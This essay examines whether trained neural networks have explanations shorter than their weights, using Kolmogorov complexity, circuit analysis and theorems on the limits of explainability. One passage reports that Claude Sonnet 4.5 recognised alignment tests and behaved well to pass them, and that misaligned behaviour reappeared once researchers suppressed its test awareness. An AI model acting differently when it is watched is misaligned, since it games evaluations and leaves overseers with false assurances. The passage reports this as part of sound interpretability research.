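# Whether trained neural networks have explanations shorter than themselves

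## What counts as an explanation of a network, and how its length is measured

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The numbers that these steps multiply and add are called weights, or parameters. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large body of examples. After training, the weights and the architecture (the fixed plan of steps) determine everything the network does. Anyone with the weight file can compute the output for any input and inspect every intermediate number.

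Researchers know a network's arithmetic perfectly and still struggle to say why the network behaves as it does, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a paradox. They lack an account short enough for a person to take in. Whether a large network has one is an open question, and the view that it has none is sometimes called "irreducible complexity", a phrase also used for an unrelated argument against evolution. Three questions are easily confused here: how long a description is, how hard it is to understand, and how much work it takes to predict the network's behavior from it.

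### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back, so after any layer the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all the layers up to that point.

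Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. An attention head takes some of the information in the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

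GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 such layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added their outputs to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. This is one reason nobody can simply read off what each dimension represents.

### Taking a network apart

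Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by their internal workings. It is modeled on reverse engineering in software, where a programmer who has only a program's compiled binary can sometimes work back to readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

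Splitting a network into parts is already hard, because the obvious parts are neurons and heads, and a single one of either often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a variable that the network's computation uses, such as whether the text is in French, and is usually pictured as a direction in the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables in use. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may hold more features than its residual stream has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. This makes it harder to measure explanations, since the length of a list of features depends on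 what counts as a feature.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that suffices for a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it operationally as a sparse set of components and connections that retains much of the full model's performance on one task. To find a circuit, researchers interfere with the network and observe how its output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation (the value it produces on a given input) with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input.

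Activation patching is more targeted. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The experimenter runs the model on each prompt, then runs the French one again with a single component's activation copied over from the Italian run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. The method detects only what differs between the prompts, so it misses whatever part of the network ensures that the answer is a city, since that part does the same thing in both runs. Copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one tests whether the component is necessary for the original answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient.

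The type of ablation used in these tests can change whether a circuit passes, and can even reverse the ranking of the methods that find circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, therefore reports several checks side by side.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to write that thing down in a fixed language. A string of a million zeros is long to write out and short to describe, and Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, captures the difference. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, put it in words: K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the object x, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the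 version for functions in symbols:

K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }

Here p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. For a network, f maps every possible input to the network's output. K(f) therefore depends only on the outputs, not on how the network computes them.

The complexity K(x) of a string x is never more than the length of x plus a constant, since a program can always contain the string and an instruction to print it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows by counting that most strings have no program much shorter than this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of the strings have a complexity of n − c or more. With c = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than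 itself. A string with no description much shorter than itself is called incompressible. Trained weights are not drawn at random, so the counting argument does not show whether a particular network is incompressible.

By the invariance theorem, changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant that does not depend on f. The shortest program for f in one language becomes a program for f in a second language when an interpreter for the first is put in front of it. The interpreter's length does not depend on f, and the same construction works in reverse. Kolmogorov thought that reasonable languages would give the text of *War and Peace* a practically unique complexity (quoted in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, 2010).

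An interpreter takes up between a few hundred kilobytes and tens of megabytes, which is tiny compared with a large network's weights but can be large compared with a one-megabyte explanation. For an explanation that short, the language it is written in and what the reader already knows may change its length considerably. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related argument, that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader starts with.

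No procedure computes K. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, reproduces the classic proof by contradiction. Suppose some program could calculate the complexity of any string. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m bits. The extended program consists of the original, the added lines and the number m, which takes only about log₂ m bits to write. For a large enough m, its total length is well below m bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than m bits can print that string.

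One can still approximate K(x) from above by running every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, noting the length of the shortest that has printed x, and then allowing more steps. The estimate never rises, and in the limit it reaches K(x). But some programs will still be running at any given moment, and there is no general test for whether one of them will eventually print x and halt, so there is no general way to know how much further the estimate will fall. Vitányi notes that no computable method converges to K(x) from below.

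Ordinary file compression also gives only an upper bound on K, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original. A zip program detects little structure in the digits of pi, although a few lines of code can print a billion of them. Vitányi assumes that natural data rarely contain such hidden structure, in which case a good compressor gets close to K. This is a working assumption, and it is unclear whether trained weights count as natural data.

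### Three sizes

The size of the weight file is easy to calculate. A language model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes.

The complexity of the function those weights compute, K(f), is a different quantity. It is at most the size of the file plus a short program for the architecture, and it may be much less, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The file therefore contains information that does not affect any output, and a program for f can omit it. Shaw and colleagues conclude from earlier work on compression that the true complexity of networks can be far smaller than a naive parameter count suggests.

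Another benchmark is how much a person can read. A long book is about one megabyte (MB) of text, so the 140 GB file is as long as 140,000 books. Reading them nonstop, at twelve hours a book, would take about 190 years. A human-scale description, one that a person could read and hold in mind, runs from a page to a few books (a few kilobytes to a few megabytes). A method that shrank the file to a quarter of its size would be useful engineering and good evidence about K(f), but the result would still be as long as 35,000 books.

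Length is also a poor guide to how hard a description is to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard explanations as compressions that help someone understand, and they note that a zip file need not do so. Conversely, the longer description is easier to understand for the smallest model that Elhage and colleagues consider, a transformer with no layers. It turns the current token into a vector and the vector directly into scores for the next token. Multiplying its two weight matrices gives a table that anyone can look up, with a score for every possible next token after each token (such as "Obama" after "Barack"). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a vector of 768 numbers, the two matrices hold about 77 million weights, while the table has 2.5 billion entries, over thirty times as many.

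### Exact, approximate and partial explanations

A complete explanation is one from which a reader could recover the network's output on every input. Since such an account amounts to a program for f, it cannot be shorter than K(f), give or take a constant. Most explanations are approximate, and then one has to say how to count the errors. Rao sets out two measures for an explanation g, with d as the distance between two outputs:

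- worst-case error, the largest value of d(f(x), g(x)) over all inputs x
- expected error, the average of d(f(x), g(x)) over inputs from a stated distribution, such as ordinary web text

An explanation of a chatbot could be right about every normal conversation but wrong about one rare phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. Its expected error would be close to zero, but its worst-case error would be large. Such an explanation may be adequate for a user who wants a general idea of the system, but useless to an auditor looking for a backdoor.

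The length of the shortest explanation depends on how much error is tolerated. Rao writes κ(δ) for the length of the shortest explanation with error at most δ. As δ grows, κ(δ) falls or stays the same, and at zero worst-case error it equals K(f). Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point, citing Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also name the metric.

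They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. For example, two programs may both add numbers correctly, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up stored sums. Each is behaviourally faithful to the other, but not explanatorily faithful. K(f) depends only on the outputs, so an explanation that must also match the network's steps may need to be longer than K(f).

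Explanations also differ in how much of the network they cover. A local explanation in Rao's sense has to be right only near one input. A circuit covers one task. In the main task that Bayat Makou and colleagues study, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. A short account of this copying does not explain how the same model translates or does arithmetic, so it does not show that the whole network has a short explanation.

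Even this narrow task has no unique explanation. The team extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, using sets of rarer and more common tokens. The circuits had different connections, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the token sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on the search that produced it. Its measured accuracy also depends on the test. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components instead of only the connections that the search selected, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can thus look both small and faithful because its description leaves out connections that the test kept, and an accurate measure of its length would have to include them.

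## The objection that a complete explanation is the network itself

If the description of a circuit had to cover every task the network performs, on every input, it might grow until it was as large as the network. Critics of full reverse engineering expect exactly that, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a network must be complete, giving its output on every input.
2. The network needs all the detail in its weights to produce those outputs, so no shorter account recovers them all.
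3. An account as detailed as the weights is as hard to understand as the weights.

Therefore an explanation of a network is as large and as opaque as the network.

The premise that a network needs all its detail is strictly false, since rotating the coordinates of the residual stream changes the weights without changing any output. But the argument still holds if the network needs even a quarter of its detail, because a quarter of a 140 GB file is far more than a person could read. The objection also has formal versions, such as the theorem in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) that no AI performing well in a complex environment can have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

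### Bonini's paradox and the map as large as its territory

The objection is older than today's networks. Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote a computer simulation of a business firm that made detailed production and pricing decisions. He could quickly generate many years of decisions and vary both the firm's procedures and its surroundings. But in his 1963 dissertation he admitted that he could not fully explain the firm's behaviour. The model was too complex for him to trace a pattern of behaviour through it and "pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism".

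William Starbuck, a fellow student who had abandoned his own attempt to simulate a firm, named the problem Bonini's paradox. Starbuck (2004) writes in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* that as a model becomes more realistic, it also becomes as hard to understand as the process it represents. He adds that recording every step of the calculation helps little, because the record has so many tiny steps that it needs its own analysis. Researchers who can read every activation in a neural network have the same problem.

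Bonini's experience shows that someone can build a model, have full access to it and still not understand it. He had not found a shorter account of his firm, but one may have existed.

Two well-known stories make a similar point about maps as large as the country they show. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a character describes a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight, so people now use the country as its own map. In Jorge Luis Borges's "On Exactitude in Science" (1946), an empire's mapmakers complete such a map, but later generations find it useless and leave it to the weather. A network's weight file is like these maps because it is exact and complete.

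Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that the problem gets worse as networks grow. Studies have found that too much information overwhelms users, which limits how much a useful explanation can contain, while model size has no such limit. A one-megabyte explanation of a 140 GB model has to condense it by a factor of 140,000, and for a model ten times as large the factor is 1.4 million. Diagrams can raise the limit somewhat, but according to Sarkar, anything short of a full list of parameters and activations loses some of what went into a prediction, and the loss grows with the number of parameters.

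That last step treats file size as a measure of how much there is to explain. Sarkar mentions a reason to doubt this, the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If so, a network can grow much larger without its behaviour becoming correspondingly more complex.

### Explanations that answer one question

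One reply to the objection is that an explanation need not be complete. On this view, an explanation answers a particular question and may omit whatever that question does not require. Maps are useful for the same reason, since a road map leaves out trees and other details that drivers do not need. Starbuck drew a similar lesson from Bonini's paradox, that people need theories to simplify the world as well as to represent it.

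In one of Sarkar's everyday examples, a boy who has eaten his brother's dessert explains that his brother stole a sausage from him first. His mother wants to know why he ate both portions when each child was supposed to have one, and his answer addresses that question without the account of his neurons that she does not want. Citing a review of research on human explanation, Sarkar notes that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select a few causes from a sometimes infinite number.

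Some work on language models already has this form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. The researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the perfect score was misleading.

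Other questions are harder to narrow down, such as whether a model would ever help someone make a weapon, which depends on all possible inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object that simplified accounts lose the "long tail of edge cases", the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They argue that the risks often lie in these cases. An account can miss these inputs and still have a low expected error.

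A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, argues that a person who examines only the parts of a network that seem relevant to a question cannot be certain of the answer without also showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. Showing this seems to require all the network's detail again.

The commenter's point is strong against anyone who wants certainty about a network with no known organization. But a claim about every input does not always need a complete explanation. If a program's last step is to double a whole number and print the result, we know it never prints an odd number, even if we don't know how it arrived at the number it doubled. Researchers would have to find out empirically how many of the questions people ask about networks have such shortcuts.

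### Go, balloons and the detail of the world

The premise that a network needs nearly all its detail is the least obvious of the three. The best-known argument for it is in Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), which starts from the same puzzle as Bonini. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students readily understand those lines. But after training, nobody feels they understand how the network uses its millions of weights to distinguish cats from dogs.

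Their explanation is that only some tasks have short solutions. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, cannot lose. People have long tried to condense Go into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed: after any small number of rules, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better. A summary of the most important rules therefore leaves out much of what makes a strong player strong.

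They attribute this partly to the number of possible games. Even counting only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so knowledge that rules out half of them is almost useless. But a game can have a huge number of possible games and still have a short solution. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With enough large heaps, there are more possible games than in Go, but one rule gives perfect play: write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of ones in every column. Centuries of effort have produced no comparable rule for Go, which is better evidence than the number of possible games.

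Even Go has a short program for perfect play. It tries every legal continuation to the end of the game and picks a move that guarantees the best achievable result, but no computer could finish the search. The heavy tail is therefore in the rules that a player can apply in a reasonable time. This is separate from the total length of a description. A trained Go network also plays imperfectly, so a complete account of it would have to reproduce its particular mistakes.

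Lillicrap and Kording then ask where the brain falls on this scale. It might be easier to describe than Go, or so much harder that no compact description exists under any realistic assumption. They lean towards the second view because a system that does many things should be less compressible than one that only plays Go or only recognizes images, and people do both. They also point out that much human knowledge is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them must have stored them.

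The amount of space such facts take up is much less certain. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that people know possibly megabytes about each, and certainly more than a few bytes. At one megabyte per category, the total is 30 gigabytes, or 30,000 long books. At 100 bytes, it is three megabytes, or three books. Their range includes both figures, so it does not settle whether this knowledge has a description short enough for a person to read.

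They do not rule out a shorter explanation. Someone might find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, though they propose a demanding test for it, that engineers should be able to use it to write a strong Go player or image recognizer without training. Until someone finds such a language, they recommend explaining networks by the rules that train them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reason similarly about current models, whose weights take up terabytes. In AI Frontiers, they doubt that anyone could condense a model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph of text. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably simplify the model and make it orders of magnitude more efficient. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved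 ages ago.

The argument works well against a paragraph-long explanation, but people can read three books, which hold three thousand times as much as a kilobyte. A short description also does not always give an efficient system. Perfect play in Go, for example, is easy to define, but no one knows how to compute it efficiently. Hinton's remark shows that programmers had not found simple rules, not that none exist. Some of the article's own evidence suggests that networks do not need all their detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that models often keep largely the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Many edge cases may still change, but if most behaviour survives the loss of a layer, a shorter account might cover most behaviour too.

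### The view that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also dispute this premise. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They equate structure with compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a list of measurements of an idealized pendulum's position, however long the list is. The natural world has this kind of structure, and so does the training data drawn from it. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of that structure, so its internal workings should have a description shorter than a list of everything it does.

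They call the ideal version of this description the network's ur-explanation. It explains the network's behaviour on a given range of inputs in terms of the structures the network has learned, and it provides a definite standard for judging how faithful an explanation is.

The definition still does not make the ur-explanation short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as the computations that lead from input to output over the network's learned representations. Without further compression, those computations could be the entire network. The argument from structure supports such compression only for what the network has generalized. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may have memorized some answers, or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A fact about balloons, for example, has no underlying equation. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect some compression, but does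 not establish how much.

### A long account arranged in layers

One reply is that even an enormous complete account might be usable if it were well organized. Few people read an encyclopedia from beginning to end, but each article is easy to understand on its own. On this view, the objection rests on a false premise, that an account as detailed as the weights must be as opaque as they are.

Organizing a long explanation in layers could make it much easier to navigate. At two kilobytes a page, an explanation as long as a 140 GB weight file would have 70 million pages. If each page pointed to ten more detailed ones, a reader could get from a single summary page at the top to any page at the bottom in eight steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a coarser set of layers from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses,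 and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. They say that for neural networks, the machinery is essentially known already, but explanations are missing at the other two levels.

Such an arrangement works only if each summary is true of everything below it. That is easy if the parts of a system are largely independent but hard if they interact, as the subroutines in Bonini's model did and as the layers of a transformer do through their shared residual stream. The hidden structure that worried Gao's commenter could lie in an interaction that no summary mentions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a huge automatically extracted graph may be faithful but unreadable, while a tiny hand-labelled circuit may be readable but incomplete. The layers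 of summaries would have to connect the two, so sorting the graph into folders would not be enough.

Even a short explanation might be impossible for humans to understand, because a network might use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms. They hope otherwise, and call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids, can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some still undefined class. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, but they think interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is.

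### Interpretability researchers on the goal of full understanding

In 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, and Nanda (2025) presented the change that December in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with its own and other people's progress, and considered near-complete reverse engineering still far out of reach.

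Some of its reasons concern the methods. Breaking activations down into features leaves a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing. Networks also "self-repair": when an experimenter disables one component, others partly make up for it, so the experiment understates what the component normally does. Other reasons concern how people now use models. Long conversations and external tools make the overall computation more complicated. None of this proves that a short complete account is impossible. The team does not claim that it does, and regards ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several.

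Hendrycks and Hiscott add an example of the work involved. In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one task. After months of intensive work, they had identified a group of components that seemed responsible, but those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The example shows how little of a large model researchers could cover in months of work in 2023, though one case can't establish how much work better methods would need.

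Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the view that faithful explanations grow with the systems they explain until they are useless. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not discouraged. This is a reason to keep trying, but it does not refute any of the three premises. Full access makes experiments easier to run but does not make their results short, and Lillicrap and Kording were pessimistic about networks to which they had full access.

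Gao defends the ambitious goal with evidence that explanations of particular behaviours can be made smaller. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for one simple behaviour that contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they did not try to explain the MLP layers. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, in circuits that a person can often understand fully in a day. However, they trained the models for this work from scratch to have few connections. Gao guesses that the approach will extend to existing models, but he concedes that fully understanding neural networks may not be possible. He says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding devised so far.

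## What Kolmogorov complexity proves about exact explanations

Whether a complete account of a network has to be long is partly a mathematical question. A function picked at random almost certainly has no description much shorter than a full list of its outputs.

### Counting short programs

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. With 10 inputs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a table of 1,024 bits specifies the function completely, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables. Each table is a string of bits, so the counting argument for strings applies. By Rao's count, fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁵ programs are at least 10 bits shorter than the table, so they can specify fewer than one table in 512.

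Parity is one of the exceptions. It returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and one line of code computes it for any number of inputs. Its truth table doubles in length with each extra input and has over a billion bits at 30 inputs.

Rao also claims that if an explanation of a random function is even slightly shorter than the function's table, it will probably be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation can store three quarters of the table and answer 0 everywhere else. About half of those 0s will be right, so it will be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's proof multiplies the number of short programs by the chance that any one of them matches a random table on more than three quarters of the inputs. That product is small only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, so the claim holds only up to that length.

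### Why trained networks are not random draws

The counting argument treats all functions as equally likely, but a neural network with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) sampled random weights 100 million times for a small network with seven binary inputs and recorded which of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity by applying a measure related to file compression to its 128-bit table of outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. But the number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, and in the standard network the two effects nearly cancelled out, so random weights were about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

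The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. To check that the bias towards simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a much wider range. These networks also fitted the training examples perfectly, but made many more mistakes on simple targets and tended to learn functions more complex than the target.

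Nobody has fully explained why neural networks are biased towards simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes a general argument that any strong bias in a map from weights to functions should favour simple functions, but notes that this does not explain why networks are biased at all. Most of the direct evidence comes from small networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found the bias in one and argued on theoretical grounds that larger ones should share it. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that deep transformers typically learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many.

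Functions with short programs are not always simple for a network. According to *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), random deep networks produce functions that are insensitive to large changes in their inputs, so some functions with short programs are unlikely to appear. Parity is presumably one of them, since changing any single input reverses its output. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes related work on transformers and functions such as the parity of a few chosen inputs. Researchers were able to use the transformers' extreme simplicity bias to construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn.

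The bias also does not make every trained network simple, because a network that fits complicated data has to be complicated itself. Mingard and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that excluded every function above a set complexity. The learners typically could not fit the training data until the limit reached the complexity of the target.

For a language model, the table of outputs is a poor benchmark. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need an entry for each of about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A 140 GB weight file describes the same function and is already far shorter. How far K(f) lies below the size of that file remains an open question, which experiments on 128-bit tables cannot resolve.

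### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem applies to every function, random or not. If K(g) is below K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f give different outputs on at least one input. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f.
2. So K(f) would be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller.

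The theorem adds little to the definition of K(f), and even the constant is unnecessary if both complexities use the same programming language. Rao takes a closely related result to mean that no perfect explanation can be simpler than "the model itself". This is true if "the model itself" means the shortest program for f, but not if it means the weights. Suppose an engineer sets the weights of a 140 GB network by hand so that it computes the parity of 1,000 inputs. A one-line explanation of this network is consistent with the theorem, because K(f) is about one line.

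The theorem also doesn't imply that a shorter explanation is bad. Rao derives a minimum worst-case error from the theorem, equal to the smallest possible change in a single output. This is one wrong answer on one input for a yes-or-no classifier, and could be a difference in the last decimal place of one probability after one prompt for a language model.

Rao also argues that the average error must be above zero for any explanation shorter than K(f). For functions like the Boolean ones here, this is correct if every input has some probability of occurring. But Rao extends the proof to distributions that leave out some inputs, and the proof fails for those. For example, suppose f takes 20 binary inputs. When the first input is 0, f returns the parity of the others. When the first input is 1, f looks up the answer in a random table of 524,288 bits, or 64 kilobytes, so K(f) is almost certainly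 about 64 kilobytes or more. If the distribution contains only inputs that start with 0, the one-line explanation "return the parity" has an average error of exactly zero.

Rao reasons that one could recover f from such a short explanation by adding corrections for the missing inputs, and that the total length would be less than K(f). In this example the corrections alone take up 64 kilobytes.

Even when every input has some probability, the average error can be tiny. If one input in a million starts with 1, the one-line explanation is wrong about once in two million inputs. Language is an extreme case, since almost all strings of 1,000 tokens are gibberish that nobody will ever type. A short account could in principle match a model on everything people write, even if the model's behavior on gibberish made K(f) enormous. That account could still miss a backdoor triggered by a meaningless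 string.

Rao also makes an argument about functions whose output changes only gradually with their inputs. One can explain such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and storing one value for each. If the output changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, and the tolerated error is 0.05, a function of four inputs between 0 and 1 needs 160,000 cubes, while a function of 100 inputs needs 10²⁰⁰. These numbers apply only to this method. The average of 100 inputs also changes gradually, and it takes one line to describe. This contradicts Rao's lower bound, which is supposed to hold for every gradual function.

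### Performance, complexity and the length of an explanation

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, by Atsushi Suzuki and Jing Wang, also takes account of the task the AI performs. It proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, people can interpret the explanation of the AI, and that explanation is completely faithful.

To state this as mathematics, let x be an input and y the right output. The complexity of the environment is the average of C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The AI assigns a probability Q(y | x) to each possible output, and the measure of its performance is the average of −log₂ Q(y | x), called the log perplexity. This is 0 bits if the AI is certain of the right output, and 3 bits if it gives that output a probability of one in eight. An explanation is completely faithful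 if a fixed program can compute the AI's probabilities from it to any precision. Since interpretability is hard to define, Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness, on the grounds that nobody can interpret an explanation too long to read. On average, and up to small terms:

log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x)

The proof builds a program that prints y from x. The explanation for input x is enough to compute the probability of every possible output. A standard coding method gives likely outputs short codes, so specifying y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) more bits. The explanation followed by this code is enough to produce y from x, so together they cannot be much shorter than C(y | x). The small terms cover the decoding program and a marker for where the explanation ends.

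If the environment is complex and the AI performs well, the explanation therefore has to be long. But the inequality can only require a modest length, because a program can print y by containing it, so C(y | x) is never more than the length of y plus a constant. For a 1,000-word answer, the lower bound on the explanation's length is at most about 6 kilobytes, or 48,000 bits. A 140 GB weight file is over 20 million times as long. For an uncompressed color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the lower bound is at most about three megabytes, the length of three books.

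These figures are for explanations of the AI's behaviour on one input. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole AI must be at least as long as any single-input explanation, up to a constant, but this only raises the bound to about the length of the longest answer. If the AI always gives the same answer y to x, then "the output is y" is a completely faithful explanation for that input. When the AI is right, this explanation is about as short as the inequality allows.

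The inequality gives a stronger lower bound if we treat a long list of questions as a single input and all the answers as a single output. Suppose a model can output the phone numbers of a million people, each with ten random digits. The complexity of the whole list is about 33 million bits, so any complete explanation of the model takes up at least about four megabytes. To apply this bound, we have to know how much unpredictable information the model has learned.

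A complex environment does not by itself require a long explanation. If the right output is a new sequence of 1,000 coin tosses each time, C(y | x) is about 1,000 bits, but the log perplexity of the best possible AI is also 1,000 bits, so the explanation can be very short. The inequality matters only for outputs that the AI predicts well and that no short program can produce. In Suzuki and Wang's example, the right answer is always the same incompressible string. A perfect AI and any complete explanation of it must both contain that string.

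The paper acknowledges that its theorem covers only completely faithful explanations and ignores computing time. It leaves approximate explanations to future work. According to the paper, there is little hope of ever calculating the complexity of a real environment, so it remains a hypothesis that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the theorem to rule out readable explanations. In support of this hypothesis, the paper notes that no program generated text well enough before large language models.

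They also consider the objection that a long explanation might be readable if it were regular, like the digits 01 repeated a million times. They answer that regular text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem would also exclude. This answer covers repetitive text but not a long account organized like an encyclopedia, which has no very short equivalent.

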